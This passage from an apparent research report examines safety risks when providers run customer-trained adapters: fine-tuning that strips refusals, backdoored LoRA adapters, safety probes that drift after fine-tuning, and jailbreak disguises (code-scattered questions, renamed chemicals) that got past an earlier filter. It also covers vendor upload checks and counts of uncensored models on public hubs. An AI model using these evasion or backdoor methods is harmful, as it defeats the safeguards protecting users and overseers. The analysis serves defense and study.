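Allowing changes only near the top of the model may still reduce the harm. When the same researchers trained only the top four layers on 100 harmful examples, five of six models lost most of their refusals. But for four of the six, a safety classifier rated at most 28% of the answers as unsafe, compared with at least half in their experiment on the bottom four layers. Offsite tuning could use an adapter of only top layers, but Xiao and colleagues found such adapters perform clearly worse on ordinary tasks.

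The evidence favors using these corrections when the harm seems accidental, and rejecting the adapter when the provider suspects malice. After any correction, the provider should repeat its refusal tests on the full model. The provider has none of the customer's data, so it also needs the customer's help to check that the adapter still does its job.

### Filters around the hosted model

A filter is a classifier that checks requests, answers or both and blocks any it labels harmful. It can stop a harmful answer whether the cause is an adapter trained carelessly, an adapter trained maliciously or a clever prompt.

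*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked requests and answers separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question through computer code, or by telling Claude to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. The newer version checks each answer together with the request that led to it. To save computing power, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

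Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and none found a method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Expert attackers had found such methods for the preceding version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Filters are not unbreakable, but these results are strong evidence that they can work.

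Those testers could only write prompts, while a customer who returns an adapter can change the model behind the filter. Disguising a request usually makes the answer worse. Two disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. A customer could train an adapter to read and write a private code fluently, which might prevent this loss of accuracy and make both the request and the answer look harmless. The testers' results don't show how well the filter would work against such an adapter.

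An adapter can also interfere with the filter directly. The low-compute classifier in Anthropic's final system is a probe that reads the model's internal state, which an adapter alters. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognize harmful requests in each original model, then used it on the model after harmful fine-tuning. The probe still tended to score harmful requests higher than harmless ones, but all the scores had shifted, so the original cutoff was often wrong. In 49 of 72 tests, its accuracy was 60% or lower. Resetting the cutoff with harmless prompts gave accuracies from 45% to 97%. A provider should therefore recheck a probe for every adapter, or use a separate classifier that reads only the text.

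### Access limits and logs

A provider can restrict access to an adapted model to the customer's own staff. If a hospital's adapter has weakened the model's refusals, this keeps out most people who might exploit it. The restriction does little if the customer is the attacker, but checking customers' identities and limiting their usage would make an attack riskier and slower.

Logs help with problems that tests and filters miss. If the provider records which adapter produced each answer, it can trace a harmful answer to its source and look for others like it. A strange phrase that appears before several harmful answers could be a backdoor's trigger. The provider can then withdraw the adapter, which is easiest if it loaded the adapter beside the original weights instead of merging the two. Full logs may be unacceptable to a customer who chose offsite tuning for privacy. Keeping only the exchanges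 that a filter flags would expose much less, but would leave no record of the harmful answers the filter missed.

None of these safeguards applies to the emulator on the customer's machine, so the customer can keep running it with the uncorrected adapter.

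## What companies that accept user-trained adapters do

No company appears to sell offsite tuning as a product. One could be using it under a private contract, but the public record consists of research. That research continues. For example, *LLEOT* (Zhong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant that aims to improve privacy.

Other products work partly like offsite tuning. Apple gave developers a model to train adapters on, and several cloud companies run adapters that customers trained elsewhere. Their documentation gives some idea of which checks companies use.

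### Apple's adapter toolkit

Apple's devices come with a language model that Apple says has about 3 billion parameters. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a program that let registered developers download a copy of this model and train a LoRA adapter for it. They needed a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or a Linux machine with a graphics processor. Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. The finished adapter took up about 160 megabytes, and users' devices downloaded it from a server.

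The developer trained on the same version of the model that would later run the adapter, not on a compressed emulator. This removes the main uncertainty in offsite tuning, which is whether a change trained on the emulator will carry over to the full model. Developers could therefore test an adapter properly before releasing it, but a dishonest developer could also be fairly sure that refusals missing in local tests would be missing on users' devices.

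Developers didn't need permission to train an adapter or test it on their own machines. To release an app that used one, they had to request an entitlement, Apple's authorization for an app to use a restricted feature. Apple could refuse the request, but that would not stop a person who stripped the model of its refusals and kept it for private use. Apple did not describe any inspection of the adapter itself in the toolkit's instructions. It left safety testing to developers, with one sentence of advice: "Be sure to also evaluate your adapter for AI safety."

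Apple's license was somewhat more demanding. It defined an adapter as something that fine-tunes the model for a purpose Apple's acceptable-use rules permit, and it treated using the model through an adapter like any other use, so developers could not argue that the rules applied only to the original model. In the clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, developers also agreed to "maintain reasonable guardrails" that support those rules. The clause set no test that an adapter must pass, so its main use was probably to let Apple act after something had gone wrong.

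Apple also had its own guardrails. *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Reference*, a third-party guide for developers, includes a command that loads the model with both an adapter and a guardrail setting, so an app could run an adapted model with Apple's guardrails in place. There appear to be no published measurements of how well the guardrails worked when an adapter had weakened the model's own refusals.

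Apple stopped supporting adapters in 2026, and the last version of the toolkit doesn't work with the version 27 operating systems. A developer who asked about an update in a forum thread titled *Adapter Training Toolkit* was told that Apple no longer supported adapters as of those systems. The reply gave no reason, so the decision is not evidence that adapters proved unsafe.

### Microsoft's adapters for Phi Silica

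Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* describes how developers can train an adapter for Phi Silica, a small language model that runs on certain Windows PCs. The developer submits examples to a training job in Microsoft's cloud. The job usually takes 45 to 60 minutes, and the developer then downloads the adapter and loads it on a PC through an experimental programming interface.

Unlike in offsite tuning, the customer sends its data to Microsoft's servers for training. However, Microsoft tells customers that it has no access to their training data. If so, its staff know about as little about the examples as a provider in offsite tuning would. The instructions for these jobs don't mention any automatic screening of the data.

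Microsoft warns that a fine-tuned model can pick up stereotypes and other harmful content from its training data, lose general abilities if the data are too narrow, or repeat passages from the data word for word. It makes customers responsible for removing personal information and advises them to monitor and audit the model's answers. It does not list the risk that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals. A careless customer is especially likely to overlook this risk because nothing in the data would look wrong.

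The main documented safeguard is content filtering. By default, Microsoft checks both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A developer can adjust the strictness for each category, but Microsoft always blocks the most severe content. Like the filters around a hosted model, these should still work when an adapter has weakened the model's refusals.

The filters would not catch everything. A fraudulent email may contain no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, so an adapter that made the model better at fraud could get past all four categories. Microsoft has not released evaluation results for Phi Silica, which makes it hard to judge how well the filters work even without an adapter. Prompts and answers also stay on the user's PC, so Microsoft lacks the central log that a provider hosting the full model could search for harmful answers the filters missed.

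### Services that run uploaded adapters

Several cloud companies offer a closer commercial equivalent to the last step of offsite tuning by letting customers upload an adapter and run it on the company's servers. Like a provider in offsite tuning, the company receives the adapter's weights without the training data, and it could test the adapted model before anyone uses it.

Together AI accepts adapters trained on its platform or elsewhere. A customer can upload an adapter from a computer or import it from Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models. Together AI then automatically checks that the weights are in the safetensors format and that the adapter is compatible with its base model, the model it modifies. The customer can then deploy the adapter merged with the base model.

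Safetensors files hold numbers and no executable code, so requiring them helps protect the company's servers from malicious software. The requirement doesn't stop an adapter from removing the model's refusals, because harmful weights are also just numbers. The compatibility check doesn't stop this either, because an adapter that removes every refusal can still fit the base model.

The requirements in Fireworks AI's *Custom Models*, Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters* and the instructions from W&B (Weights & Biases) are also technical.

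| Service | Main documented requirements | How the adapter runs |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Safetensors format; supported base model | Merged into the base model |
| Fireworks AI | Rank from 4 to 64; changes only to listed types of matrix | On computing capacity reserved for the customer |
| Cloudflare | Rank of at most 32; file smaller than 300 megabytes; fixed file names | Loaded when a request names it |
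| W&B | Standard adapter format; supported base model; storage in one region | Loaded when a request names it |

None of these companies describes, in its upload instructions, testing whether the model refuses harmful requests. Fireworks AI runs a sample image through models that accept images, but only to check that the uploaded files work together.

The companies may still test how adapters behave without saying so in their upload instructions. Those instructions exist to help customers get their files accepted, and a company might keep a safety test secret so that attackers can't prepare for it. It might also monitor answers after deployment or investigate complaints. But Cloudflare tells customers that any adapter within its technical limits should generally work, which suggests that it doesn't routinely reject adapters for their behavior.

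The technical limits alone offer little protection. Lelle built backdoors into adapters of rank 8 and 16, and both Fireworks AI and Cloudflare accept those ranks. The whole-layer adapters in Xiao and colleagues' original design would not meet LoRA upload requirements, but Together AI and Fireworks AI also let customers upload entire models.

An adapter that removes refusals probably does less additional harm on Fireworks AI than it would in offsite tuning. Fireworks AI supports openly released model families such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. A customer could run an unrestricted version of these models elsewhere, so the hosting service mainly adds convenience and computing power.

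A backdoored model may harm customers other than the one who uploaded it. Fireworks AI keeps uploaded models private by default, but their owners can publish them, and anyone with an account can then deploy them. Someone who deploys a published model may have no reason to suspect that it contains a hidden trigger.

### Hosted services that test the finished model

In hosted fine-tuning, the company can examine the data as well as the result. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how it did both in 2025 for customers who fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini:

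1. Before training, Microsoft checked the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it found content above a set severity, it canceled the job and told the customer which categories were responsible.
2. After training, it held simulated conversations with the model and looked for harmful answers in the same categories. If there were too many, the customer could not deploy the model.

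Customers could not change the thresholds, whereas the filters on Phi Silica are adjustable. Microsoft kept only the final verdict on whether the model was deployable. It did not store training data in connection with the evaluation.

Offsite tuning rules out the first step, but a provider could copy the second, which needs only the finished model. Microsoft's example shows that a company can require models to pass a behavioral test before deployment and run that test automatically for ordinary customers. Microsoft's description doesn't include the test's thresholds, the number of conversations, any error rates or how many harmful models the test caught.

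The feedback could help an attacker. Microsoft told rejected customers which categories the model had failed and invited them to revise the data and resubmit the job. It also didn't charge for a training run if the finished model failed the test, which is fair to honest customers but makes repeated attempts cheaper for attackers. A provider using offsite tuning could charge for each evaluation or limit the number of attempts.

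It is unclear how much of this process still applies in late 2026. An April 2026 index, *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic*, still listed Microsoft's page on the safety evaluation under the older version of the company's AI platform. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that customers with approved access could fine-tune GPT-5 through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers. The 2025 description does not cover GPT-5, so the same two checks may not apply to it.

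OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations*, OpenAI closed the service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI does not link the closure to safety in these notices.

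In its final year, OpenAI's fine-tuning service still accepted training sets of only ten examples, according to the company's *Supervised fine-tuning*. Qi and colleagues used the same number to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo, which shows that companies can't assume a small dataset is harmless. A higher minimum would not have stopped them for long, since an attacker can add harmless examples to reach it.

The end of a large hosted service could make other arrangements more attractive to customers who need a customized model. Many will probably turn to open models, which they can train without sending their data to anyone. That option may also be partly why nobody seems to sell offsite tuning.

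### Harmful models and adapters on public hubs

Public hubs are the best place to look for harmful adapters made outside the laboratory. According to Lelle, these sites host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, which users often merge into a model after only a quick check.

The clearest count of harmful adapters comes from image generation. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) analyzed the descriptions and other metadata of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub used mainly for image generation. It found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of these models, and many of the listings indicated that the models were meant for making intimate images without consent. Many of the models are LoRA adapters, which can be made with as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes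 on a home computer. The study shows that people share harmful adapters openly and in large numbers, though it did not examine refusals in language models.

Hubs can't always test user-trained adapters by running them, because an adapter trained on sexual images of children could generate more such images. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) aims to identify these adapters without generating any images. It covers only adapters trained directly on such material, not harm that arises from combining several adapters.

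For language models, researchers have mostly counted whole models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched Hugging Face for models without safeguards. They used information from uploaders to link 17,104 language models to one another and to their training data. Starting from 1,218 models already known to be uncensored and 171 labeled datasets, their program identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers tested 84 of these at random, and all were uncensored. With a sample of that size, the program's error rate could still be about 3.5%.

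The total includes models that never had safeguards, such as the original Mistral-7B, which alone accounted for more than 19 million downloads. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often people remove refusals from models.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. The company searched Hugging Face for telltale keywords, collected everything published by 15 known producers, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. For January 2024 to early March 2026, it counted 3,471 original models whose safety behavior somebody had deliberately changed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. It did not count adapters separately, so these figures can't show how many people distribute the harmful change as an adapter, without the full model.

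Removing refusals also became much easier in November 2025, when a tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single command. The number of original uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 before its release to about 338 afterwards. Most offsite tuning customers would already know how to train a model, but a tool like this could let the others remove an emulator's refusals too, if it worked on the emulator's reduced set of layers.

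All of these counts depend heavily on what uploaders chose to reveal. Someone who removes refusals and wants downloads has a reason to advertise it. But the studies leave out two of the cases that matter most to a provider, because an uploader who plants a backdoor has a strong reason to hide it, and a developer who weakened refusals by accident would not know to mention it.

They also can't show what share of the adapters returned to a provider would be harmful. The 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues identified were 68% of the models they had linked together, but less than 2% of the 700,000 that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024. Neither percentage is a good estimate for a provider's customers, because they would have to sign a contract and return their adapters for inspection. A provider could get a better estimate by thoroughly testing a random sample of the adapters it receives, including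 ones that its detector has cleared.

The hub studies are more informative about what happens after a model becomes public. According to 10a Labs, other people turned one producer's 192 uncensored models into about 1,800 compressed copies. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in the study. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but copies under other names and on other sites can survive removal. If a customer published an emulator with its refusals removed, the provider might never regain control of the model, even if it got the first upload taken down within hours.
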